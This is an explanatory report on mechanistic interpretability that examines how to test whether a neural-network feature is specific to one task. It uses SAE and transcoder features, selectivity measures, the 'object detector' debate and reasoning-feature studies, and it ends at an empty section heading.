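# Establishing whether a neural network feature is specific to one task, and how top-k feature lists mislead

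## What features, circuits and top-k lists are

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers break a network's internal activity into smaller parts called features, work out what each feature responds to, and trace how features combine to produce a behaviour. They often report that a feature is specific to one task, usually because it appears in a ranked list of the top ten or thirty features for that task and not in the lists for other tasks. These claims matter because anyone who wants to monitor a behaviour or switch it off needs a part of the network that serves that behaviour and little else.

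In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen-3, a family of open language models, running inside mem0, a memory system that AI agents use to store facts about their users. When a new fact arrives, the model compares it with a stored one and outputs ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. The researchers label feature 159,920 in layer 27 "DELETE-associated", which a reader could easily take to mean that the feature is for deleting stored memories.

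For that stronger reading to hold, the feature would have to be a real unit of the model's computation and not a by-product of the tool that found it. It would have to be active when the model decides to delete and inactive when it decides anything else. It would also have to push the output towards DELETE, not merely be active at the time. Removing it should impair deletions and leave other decisions unchanged.

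The published check of the label covers only whether the feature appears, meaning that it ranks among the fifty features that contribute most to the output on a given prompt. On prompts held back for testing, the feature appeared in every deletion case, but only 60% of the cases in which it appeared were deletions.

### From neurons to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long vector of numbers and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token. The MLP consists of neurons, units that each output one number.

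Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them less suitable units of study than they first appear. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Attention heads, which make up an attention layer, have the same problem, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

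The usual explanation is superposition. A network may need to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. If only a few concepts are present at once, it can do this by giving each concept its own direction, which is a particular combination of activity across many neurons. Each neuron then contributes to many directions.

Neurons probably also mix meanings for reasons other than superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy network with one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but can only give the other three equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces loss, so it favours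 the neuron that mixes two meanings.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. Bricken and colleagues use this encoder and decoder:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activity of all the neurons on one token. The SAE learns the matrix $W_e$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The activation of feature $i$, written $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, is how strongly that feature is on. Each feature also has a learned direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, a vector of length one. The decoder rebuilds the original activity by adding up these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and total activation, so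 most features are at zero on any given token.

Bricken and colleagues broke the activity of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the version they studied most closely. One feature responds to Arabic script. The neuron whose activity tracked it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

A transcoder is a close relative of the SAE. It has almost the same form, which Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*:

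$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \mathbf{h}' = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

In these equations, $\mathbf{h}$ is the input to an MLP, $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of feature activations, and $\mathbf{h}'$ is a prediction of the MLP's output. $f$ is a simple function such as ReLU, and the matrices $W$ and offsets $\mathbf{b}$ are again learned. While an SAE describes the network's activity at one point, a transcoder imitates a step of its computation, so researchers can calculate how much a feature in one layer feeds a feature in a later layer without tracing the effect through the tangled neurons in between. The transcoders in the memory study have 163,840 features per layer.

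In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that roughly half of the active features in late layers each align closely with a single neuron. In their tests on one model, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when judged only by their strongest activations, but noticeably harder when the test drew on the full range of activations. A neuron can therefore look dedicated to one thing when only its strongest activations are examined.

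### From one prompt to a task's circuit

A circuit is the subset of a model's parts that researchers judge responsible for a behaviour. The word has meant many things in the literature, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing*, but in the work discussed here the parts are mostly features. Their own method produces an attribution graph, which is a circuit for a single prompt. It works as follows:

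1. Run the prompt and replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction. Add back whatever the transcoder missed as an "error node", so that the output on this prompt matches the original model exactly.
2. Freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise its activity. The direct effects of features on one another are now linear, so contributions simply add up.
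3. Draw an edge from each active feature $s$ to each later node $t$, with weight $A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$. Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much one unit of that activation adds to $t$. The node $t$ can be another feature or the score (logit) of a candidate output token.
4. Work out each node's total influence on the output. This means taking the absolute size of the edges, rescaling them so that the edges into each node sum to one, multiplying along every path to the output, and adding up the paths.
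5. Prune the graph, keeping the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence.

Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten. The number left depends heavily on the threshold. For one prompt that calls for an acronym, a threshold of 80% left 55 nodes and one of 95% left 236. Ameisen and colleagues describe their thresholds as an arbitrary choice that balances keeping important paths against keeping the graph readable. A feature can therefore be active on a prompt, and even contribute to the answer, without appearing in the pruned graph.

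Another limit is that the graph holds attention patterns fixed. It shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added an explanation of attention patterns to the graphs. The memory study holds attention fixed.

A task includes more than one prompt, so researchers have to combine graphs from several prompts. For each of three memory operations, Mao and colleagues traced 200 prompts that the model handled correctly. The operations were Write (extract facts from a conversation), Manage (choose among the four actions) and Read (answer a question from memory). They took the twenty highest-ranked features from each graph and counted how often each feature recurred. A consensus circuit also relies on recurrence, keeping whatever appears in a chosen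 share of the prompts.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) instead averages each feature's estimated effect over all examples and keeps the features whose average exceeds a threshold. This rule and a recurrence count can select different features. A feature with a very large effect on one prompt in ten may exceed the threshold but fail the recurrence count, while one with a modest effect on every prompt may pass the count but fall below the threshold.

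### Activation and attribution

A feature's activation is how strongly it is on, and its attribution is an estimate of how much it contributed to a particular output. The two are easy to confuse, but they can rank the same features in opposite orders. Suppose a stored memory reads "User owns a red car", the new fact is "User sold the car", and the model outputs DELETE. The numbers below are invented.

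| Feature responds to | Activation | Effect of one unit on the DELETE score | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text laid out as structured data | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cars | 6.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Something no longer being the case | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The formatting feature ranks first by activation and the "no longer" feature ranks last, but ranking by attribution reverses the order. A researcher who kept only the top feature would therefore explain the deletion differently depending on which ranking they used. Attribution can also be negative, when a feature makes the output less likely, and it depends on which output is being explained. For example, the cars feature might contribute a great deal to the word "car" and almost nothing to the word "DELETE".

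Evidence suggests that attribution is a better guide than activation to which features matter. On a sample of 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's total influence in the graph was the best predictor of the size of the change, followed by its direct edge to the output, and its activation was the worst.

Attribution is still an estimate, however. Marks and colleagues describe a common shortcut that multiplies the rate at which the output changes with a feature's activation by the size of the activation change being studied. It covers all features at once, without a separate run of the model for each. The shortcut was accurate for most features they checked but underestimated effects in the earliest parts of the network, so they used a slower, more accurate version.

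### Two kinds of list

Feature activations can be arranged in a table with a row for every feature and a column for every input. A feature's top-activating inputs are those with the highest activations in its row. A task's top-k feature list contains the k highest-ranked features across the columns for that task's inputs.

People name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, display the texts on which a feature is most active, along with the tokens it makes more or less likely, and label the feature by hand. The texts in such displays usually come from a broad collection unrelated to the task under study. A top-k feature list, by contrast, uses the task's own prompts, and may rank features by activation, attribution or how often they recur.

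Neither list can be inferred from the other. A feature whose top-activating inputs are all about deleting things may contribute little when the model chooses DELETE, and so rank low for the task. A feature near the top of the deletion list may be most active on something quite different, such as any short answer inside quotation marks.

Researchers also choose the value of k, and it can change within a single study. Mao and colleagues use the top twenty features per prompt to count recurrence, the top ten per task to test for causal effects, the top thirty to compare tasks, and the top fifty per prompt to check whether a label such as "DELETE-associated" holds up. A feature can pass the label check and still be missing from the comparison between tasks.

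### Removing features and comparing lists

Researchers test whether a listed feature matters by ablating it, which means removing its contribution and seeing what changes. Zero ablation sets the feature's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over a set of inputs, which removes what is specific to the prompt but keeps the typical level.

Ablation can also test a label. Given the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the larger Qwen-3 models tend to continue with "an", and Hanna and Ameisen found features for the word "accountant" already active at that point. Across many such prompts, setting features of this kind to zero made the model less likely to choose "an" where "an" was correct, but made little difference where "a" was correct.

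An ablation result is hard to interpret without a comparison, because removing almost anything from a network may disturb it. As a matched control, Mao and colleagues therefore also zero random features that are active in the same layers and at the same token. In the smallest model, zeroing the top ten Manage features lowered the probability of the model's own preferred answer by 0.209 on average, while zeroing random features raised it by 0.050. The difference, 0.259, is their measure of causal effect. For Write in the same model, the difference was 0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. These tests show that the Manage features matter for Manage, but they do not show whether the features also matter for other tasks.

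Comparing the lists of two tasks calls for a measure of overlap. The most common is the Jaccard index, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in both together:

- Task A's list: features 3, 8, 15, 20
- Task B's list: features 8, 20, 31, 44
- Shared: 2. Distinct: 6. Jaccard index: 2/6, or about 0.33

The index runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets, and it drops quickly as overlap shrinks. Two lists of thirty that share six features score 6/54, or 0.11, which is the figure Mao and colleagues report for Write and Read in the 8-billion-parameter model. Write and Manage score 0.053, corresponding to three shared features out of thirty.

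Within Manage, by contrast, the feature sets for UPDATE and DELETE have a Jaccard index of 0.558, so more than half of the features in the DELETE set are also in the UPDATE set.

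## Stating a selectivity claim and choosing a measure

The large overlap between the DELETE and UPDATE sets may conflict with the label "DELETE-associated", depending on what the label means. Researchers use "task-specific" for at least three different properties, and each requires different evidence.

### Three meanings of "task-specific"

| Claim | What it would mean for a deletion feature | Evidence it calls for |
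|---|---|---|
| Response | The feature is active mainly on prompts that call for a deletion | Activations on deletion prompts and on many other kinds of prompt |
| Use | The feature contributes to the output mainly when the model deletes something | Attribution or interventions, measured on the outputs of several tasks |
| Need | Without the feature, the model fails at deletions but still handles other decisions | Ablation, with accuracy measured separately for each task |

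A response claim is the easiest to check because it requires only the feature's activations, but it does not establish a use claim. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) examined 100 random SAE features from each layer of two of Google's open Gemma-2 language models. For each feature, they listed the twenty tokens that rank highest when the feature's direction is decoded directly as a prediction, then calculated two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score is the increase in probability of the list's highest-ranked token, weighted by its rank, when the researchers amplify the feature on a neutral prompt.

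Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Boosting it moderately did not make the model write about anything primary, and boosting it strongly made the model repeat the word "school". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it made the model write about hair.

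A feature with a low output score may still contribute to the model's output. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, possibly because they mostly feed other features and have little direct connection to particular tokens. The scores also show that a feature's inputs are a poor predictor of its effect on the output.

A model can also use a feature without needing it. If several features carry the same information, removing one may change very little. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, warn that this redundancy can lead researchers to dismiss a property that the network depends on.

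It helps to state a selectivity claim so that an experiment could refute it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) demonstrates this by strengthening one hypothesis in stages. The first version says that selective neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function, which is too vague to test. A slightly better version predicts that selective neurons exist, but some might exist by chance or without affecting what the network does. An even better version predicts that removing them lowers accuracy.

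The strongest version of a selectivity claim predicts which inputs the network will handle worse after the selective neurons are removed. For example, removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. The strongest version also includes a rival hypothesis that the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, so removing such a direction would lower accuracy more.

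The claim that feature 159,920 is "for deletion" could be rewritten in the same way. Zeroing it should lower accuracy on deletion prompts more than zeroing random active features from the same layer does. On prompts that call for ADD, UPDATE or NONE, zeroing it should lower accuracy no more than zeroing those random features does.

### The formulas and what they leave out

Most measures of selectivity start by sorting inputs into four groups. This requires a rule for when a feature counts as present, such as an activation above some threshold or a place in a top-k list.

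| | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| Input belongs to the task | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Input does not belong to the task | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The number of inputs in each group gives four measures:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{sensitivity}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

$$\text{informedness}=\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1$$

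Precision ignores task inputs where the feature is absent, so a feature that appears on one deletion prompt in a thousand, and nowhere else, scores 1. Sensitivity uses only task inputs, so a feature that is always present scores 1. Specificity uses only inputs outside the task, so a feature that never appears scores 1. It is harder for an unselective feature to score well on informedness, because features that are always present or never present score 0. However, informedness doesn't account for how common the task is.

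Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) needs no threshold. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience:

$$\text{CCMAS}=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A}}$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the feature's mean activation on task or class A, and $\mu_{\neg A}$ is its mean on everything else. If A is the class with the highest mean and activations are never negative, the score runs from 0 (equally active on all classes) to 1 (active only on A). The score uses only means, so it doesn't show whether many inputs activate the feature or just a few. It also pools all other classes, so it can hide a second class on which the feature is almost as active.

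The claim these measures test depends on what counts as the feature being present. If "present" means active, they test a response claim. If it means having a large attribution, they test a use claim, as far as the attribution is accurate. The published check on feature 159,920 uses attribution, and its results amount to a sensitivity of 1 and a precision of 0.60. The specificity can't be calculated from those two numbers alone, because it also depends on the share of test prompts that were deletions. It would be 0.78 if a quarter were deletions, but only 0.33 if half were.

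### Why precision depends on the test set

Suppose a feature is present on 90% of a task's prompts and 5% of all others. Its sensitivity is 0.90, its specificity is 0.95 and its informedness is 0.85. Its precision also depends on $\pi$, the share of the test set that belongs to the task:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.90\,\pi}{0.90\,\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

For a test set of 10,000 prompts, this gives:

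| Task's share of the prompts | Task prompts with the feature | Other prompts with the feature | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 0.15 |

The feature behaves identically in every row. A researcher who tests it on a balanced set of prompts can correctly report a precision of 0.95. But if an engineer then uses it to flag the task in ordinary text, where the task makes up 1% of inputs, about 85 of every 100 flagged inputs will be false positives. To keep a precision of 0.95 in ordinary text, the feature could activate on only about one in 2,000 inputs from outside the task.

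Precision is still the right measure of how far to trust a feature's activation as a sign of the task, as long as the test set has the same mix of inputs as the intended use. Sensitivity and specificity change less when the mix changes, but only if the non-task inputs remain of the same kind. For example, a feature that is inactive on recipes and news reports may still activate on every prompt that closely resembles the task.

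### The "object detectors" of image networks

Researchers argued about these measures for years before they had SAEs. The argument concerned single neurons, or units, in networks that classify images.

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network to recognise 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most strongly and kept only the regions that drove the activation. Paid raters named a theme shared by the images and marked those that did not fit. The unit's precision was the share of images that fitted. Around 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, and in later layers many of the themes were objects. The researchers concluded that the network had learned to detect objects without being taught to.

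This procedure could not measure sensitivity because the raters did not see how the unit responded to the many other images containing the same object. They also chose each theme from the same images they scored it on, which made a good fit more likely.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared this measure with several others in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They tested AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, using the 721,536 images it classified correctly. They randomly selected 233 units from its last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 from the next layer (fc6) and 2,239 from the one after that (fc7). To approximate the raters' judgement, they took the 60 images that activated each unit most and calculated the share that belonged to the most common category. Under the earlier rule, a unit counted as an object detector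 if this share was above 0.75.

Unit 1199 in fc6 easily passes. Of the 60 images that activate it most strongly, 59 show Monarch butterflies, so its precision is 0.98, and its CCMAS is 0.92. But the image set contains 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold that admits only the top 60 images has a sensitivity of 0.05. Seventy-two of the Monarchs do not activate the unit at all.

Lowering the threshold includes more Monarchs but also far more other images. At the threshold that maximises informedness, the unit scores a respectable 0.82, yet Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above that threshold are not Monarchs. The base rate of Monarchs is only 0.17%, so even a small share of the other images far outnumbers them.

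CCMAS misled in other ways. The fc7 unit with the highest score, 0.94, had a precision of only 0.11 among the 100 images that activated it most strongly. Unit 0 in fc7 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common category among its top images was orangutans. Such close scores were typical of fc7, where units averaged 0.848 for their best category and 0.831 for their second best, so a high CCMAS for one category does little to rule out an equally high one for another.

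Gale and colleagues also used artificial examples to show how the formula can fail. A unit that responds to a single image out of a thousand gets a perfect CCMAS of 1. A unit that is highly active on every category, but slightly more active on one, scores 0.06 even though all its strongest images come from that category.

The measures agreed so little that the choice between them largely determined which units looked selective. Across AlexNet's units, precision and CCMAS correlated at 0.38, and maximum informedness correlated at about 0.15 with either. In more recent networks, an automatic labelling method had identified some units as bus detectors. One of these units was active on 99% of bus images, but also on 64% of other images.

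Gale and colleagues concluded that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, though they accept that what counts as a detector depends partly on the definition. One modest standard they consider is that some threshold should give more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, which means that sensitivity and precision both exceed one half.

One objection is that Gale and colleagues' test is stricter than the original claim. The raters could name any theme, while Gale and colleagues tied each unit to one of AlexNet's output categories. A unit that responds to orange and black wings might detect such wings very well and still be a poor Monarch detector. Gale and colleagues suggest that unit 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere. Their result refutes the label "Monarch detector" but leaves open whether the unit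 has some other consistent meaning.

### Whether selective units matter

To test whether networks need their selective units, Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's CCMAS. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. In a network that classifies small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though this was mainly due to the early layers. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance and that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

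However, they had measured performance over all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* and measured each class separately. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered a network's overall accuracy at recognising places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. A large drop on one or two of 365 classes barely changes the average.

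More than half of the units in the layer examined most closely lowered accuracy by over 10% on at least one class when removed individually. Some of these drops could be chance, since each is the largest of a unit's drops across 365 classes. But removing the five most important units for a class together lowered accuracy on that class by about 28%, while removing random units made almost no difference.

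Selective units tended to cause larger drops on their worst-affected class but, as Leavitt and Morcos point out, that class was not always the one the unit responded to most. A response claim can therefore help researchers choose which task to test, but they still need to run the test.

Leavitt and Morcos then asked whether networks have to learn selective units in the first place, which ablating a finished network cannot show. They added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises the average CCMAS of all units:

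$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity. A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity, and a positive one encourages it. In one network, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 changed accuracy by only 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. They also checked that the penalty had not merely moved selectivity from single units into combinations of units.

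Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* that selectivity in a larger network rose sharply during the first few passes through the training data, then fell back in all but the last group of layers. Penalising selectivity from the start harmed the network's final accuracy, but penalising it from the fifth pass onwards had little effect. Throughout training, removing selective units from the last group of layers did more damage than removing random ones.

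All of these experiments concern neurons in image classifiers, and Morcos and colleagues say their results may not extend to units selective for features instead of classes. Even if a network could have worked without selective units, the trained network may still use the ones it has. But the method does carry over to learned features. A need claim requires a separate measurement for each task, because an average over all tasks can hide the effect the claim predicts.

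### Measures for learned features

Recent work has begun to apply similar measures to learned features, though often under other names. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) is the most systematic comparison. It tests 18 measures of how well a label fits a unit, which can be a neuron, an SAE feature or any other part of a network that produces one number. The experiments used neurons and linear probes (simple classifiers that read a network's activity) from vision and language models, not SAE features. The paper treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so its "recall" is what this report calls precision, and its "precision" is what this report calls sensitivity.

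A label can score perfectly on precision or sensitivity and still describe a neuron poorly. For example, a neuron might respond to dogs and cats but to no other animals. The label "animal" has perfect precision because everything that activates the neuron is an animal, and "dog" has perfect sensitivity because every dog activates it. Only "pet" scores perfectly on both.

They turned this idea into two tests. One removes the correct label from a random half of the inputs that carry it, making the label too narrow. The other adds the label to random inputs until it covers twice as many, making it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Precision never fell when the label became too broad, and sensitivity often didn't fall when it became too narrow.

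A rescaled version of informedness also failed when the label was too narrow, because many labels are rare. Suppose a feature is active on 100 inputs out of 100,000. A label that covers exactly those 100 has an informedness of 1. A label that covers only 50 of them still has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.9995, because the 50 false positives are a tiny fraction of the inputs outside the label. Informedness hardly changes, while precision falls to 0.5. This matters especially for SAE features, because most are rarely active.

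Five measures passed both tests. One is the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision}+\text{sensitivity}}$$

Another is the Jaccard index between the inputs that activate the unit and the inputs that carry the label. It always ranks labels in the same order as F1. The ordinary correlation between activation and label also passed, as did cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance over many thresholds.

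Oikarinen and colleagues then tested how well each measure identified the correct label for neurons whose function they already knew. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, F1 and the rescaled informedness each averaged 0.81, and precision averaged 0.67. Informedness therefore does better in practice than its failure on the narrow-label test might suggest. Correlation did well only when the inputs were sampled at random. Its average fell to 0.66 when half of the sample consisted of the inputs that activated the neuron most strongly.

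Like precision, F1 depends on how common the task is. The feature in the base-rate example has an F1 of 0.92 when the task makes up half of the test set and 0.26 when it makes up 1%. F1 is suitable for judging whether a label describes a feature well on a particular collection of text, but informedness is more useful for comparing results from test sets with different mixes of tasks.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) applies informedness to SAE features under the name "composite contrast score". The score is the share of task prompts on which a feature is active minus the share of neutral prompts on which it is active, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The method keeps the 300 highest-scoring features, then fixes each one at a set strength and discards those that barely change the model's output. The score measures whether a feature responds more often to task prompts than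 to neutral ones, but the second step tests only whether the feature affects the output at all. A feature could pass both steps and still influence many other tasks just as much.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) also scores a feature's inputs and outputs separately, but its input test is lenient. An explanation passes if the feature is more active, on average, on examples written to fit the explanation than on neutral ones. A feature only slightly more active on deletion prompts than on neutral text could therefore pass as a deletion feature. The output test is closer to what a use claim requires, because it compares the text produced by boosting the feature with that produced by boosting random features.

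No single score is enough to judge a response claim. It is more useful to publish the four counts, the rule for presence and a description of the other inputs. Readers can then calculate every measure that depends on the counts and estimate the precision where the task is rarer.

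## Choosing comparison inputs that rule out surface cues

The description of the comparison inputs matters because a feature is selective only relative to them. A supposed deletion feature might respond to any mention of something ending, even when the model isn't deciding what to delete. To rule that out, a researcher needs inputs that mention endings but do not call for a deletion.

### Four kinds of comparison

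| Comparison inputs | Example for a deletion feature | A selective feature should be | Rival explanation tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated tasks | Recipes, news reports | Silent | It is active on almost any text |
| Closely related tasks | Memory prompts that call for UPDATE | Silent | It responds to any conflict between a new fact and a stored one |
| The same words without the task | A request to translate "User sold the car" | Silent | It responds to words such as "sold" |
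| The same task in another form | The same memory prompt in French, or with a new layout | Active | It responds to the wording or layout of one prompt template |

Unrelated text is easy to collect, but it differs from the task in topic, vocabulary, length and layout, and any of these differences could explain why a feature is inactive on it. Inputs from closely related tasks share most of these properties with the task. Using them also requires the researcher to decide how narrow the claim is. A feature that is active for both UPDATE and DELETE is not specific to deletion, but it may be specific to resolving conflicts between memories.

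Translating a task changes its vocabulary but can leave other surface cues, such as punctuation, in place. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers gave five models the same school maths problems in six languages and looked for SAE features that were active in at least four of the languages. Of the nine shared features they describe, six respond to punctuation at the point where the reasoning ends and the answer begins.

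### The case for reasoning features

The best-documented dispute about surface cues concerns reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. Several groups have looked for the features behind this behaviour using contrastive selection. They run a model on text with and without the property of interest, then keep the features whose activity differs most.

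Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, compared moments within reasoning traces. They chose ten words like "wait" and "maybe" that suggest hesitation or reconsideration, and ranked features by how much of their activation falls near those words. They judged by hand that 46 of the top 200 features represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

They then tested ten features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activity as it writes. Seven of the ten consistently improved performance. The best raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of four problems.

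They also checked when the 46 features emerge. None had a close match in an SAE trained on the ordinary model that the reasoning model was made from. Between 51% and 60% had one after the researchers retrained that SAE on both the reasoning model and reasoning traces. This is good evidence that many of them are new. However, reasoning training also teaches a model to write "wait" and "maybe" more often, so features for those words could appear at the same stage.

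Other groups also relied on interventions. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (*How Does Chain of Thought Think?*) copied features from a run with a chain of thought into a run without one, which raised the model's score for the answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, 2025) boosted features they had linked to reasoning and reported better results on several maths benchmarks. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, 2025) found directions that made models backtrack or express uncertainty more often on 50 unseen tasks, though the directions were not SAE features.

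### What contrastive ranking measures

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that all four of these studies may have found features for the style of reasoning text. To test this, they applied contrastive selection themselves, comparing reasoning traces from two collections, one of hard maths problems and one of general questions, with ordinary web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut each to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text.

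Their main ranking uses Cohen's d, the difference between two means in units of their pooled standard deviation:

$$d_i=\frac{\bar a_i^{\,R}-\bar a_i^{\,NR}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $\bar a_i^{\,R}$ and $\bar a_i^{\,NR}$ are feature $i$'s average scores on reasoning and non-reasoning passages. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

They repeated the work with two other rankings. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random reasoning passage activates the feature more than a random non-reasoning passage does, so 0.5 is chance. The frequency ratio compares how often the feature is present:

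$$\text{frequency ratio}=\frac{\text{presence on reasoning}+0.01}{\text{presence on non-reasoning}+0.01}$$

The three rankings can disagree. A feature present on 30% of reasoning passages and no others has a high frequency ratio of 31, but an AUC of only 0.65 if ties count as half. But the rankings selected largely the same features in the model and layer where Ma and colleagues compared them.

The top 100 features had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and collection, so they separate reasoning traces from web text. But reasoning traces contain phrases such as "First, I need to" far more often than web text, and none of the rankings can distinguish a feature for the phrase from a feature for the reasoning.

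### Why an SAE might favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect features for phrases. They model the network's activity on reasoning text as

$$\mathbf{h}=a\,\mathbf{v}_1+b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ stands for a cue that recurs in many traces, such as the word "wait". The random vector $\mathbf{g}$ stands for everything that varies between traces, and it spreads evenly over $m$ other directions. The sparse code $\mathbf{z}$ minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activation:

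$$\|\mathbf{h}-W\mathbf{z}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

The columns of $W$ are the cue direction and the $m$ others, all at right angles. In this case the solution is simple. It moves each component of $\mathbf{h}$ towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and removes any component smaller than that. The cue therefore keeps a value of $a-\lambda/2$. The varied part has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{m}$ in each direction, so as $m$ grows, almost all of it falls below the cutoff. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared size of what remains is at most

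$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

For example, let $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.4$, so that the cutoff is 0.2. The cue's value falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its squared size. The code keeps about 50% of the varied part's squared size if that part spreads over 4 directions, but only about 1% if it spreads over 100. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations.

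The result depends on the assumption that the cue, unlike the reasoning, has a stable direction. If all backtracking shared a direction, the SAE could retain it as easily as it retains a word. The model also describes how a finished dictionary encodes activity, not how an SAE learns its dictionary. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, and it can support little more than that.

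### Inserting words into other text

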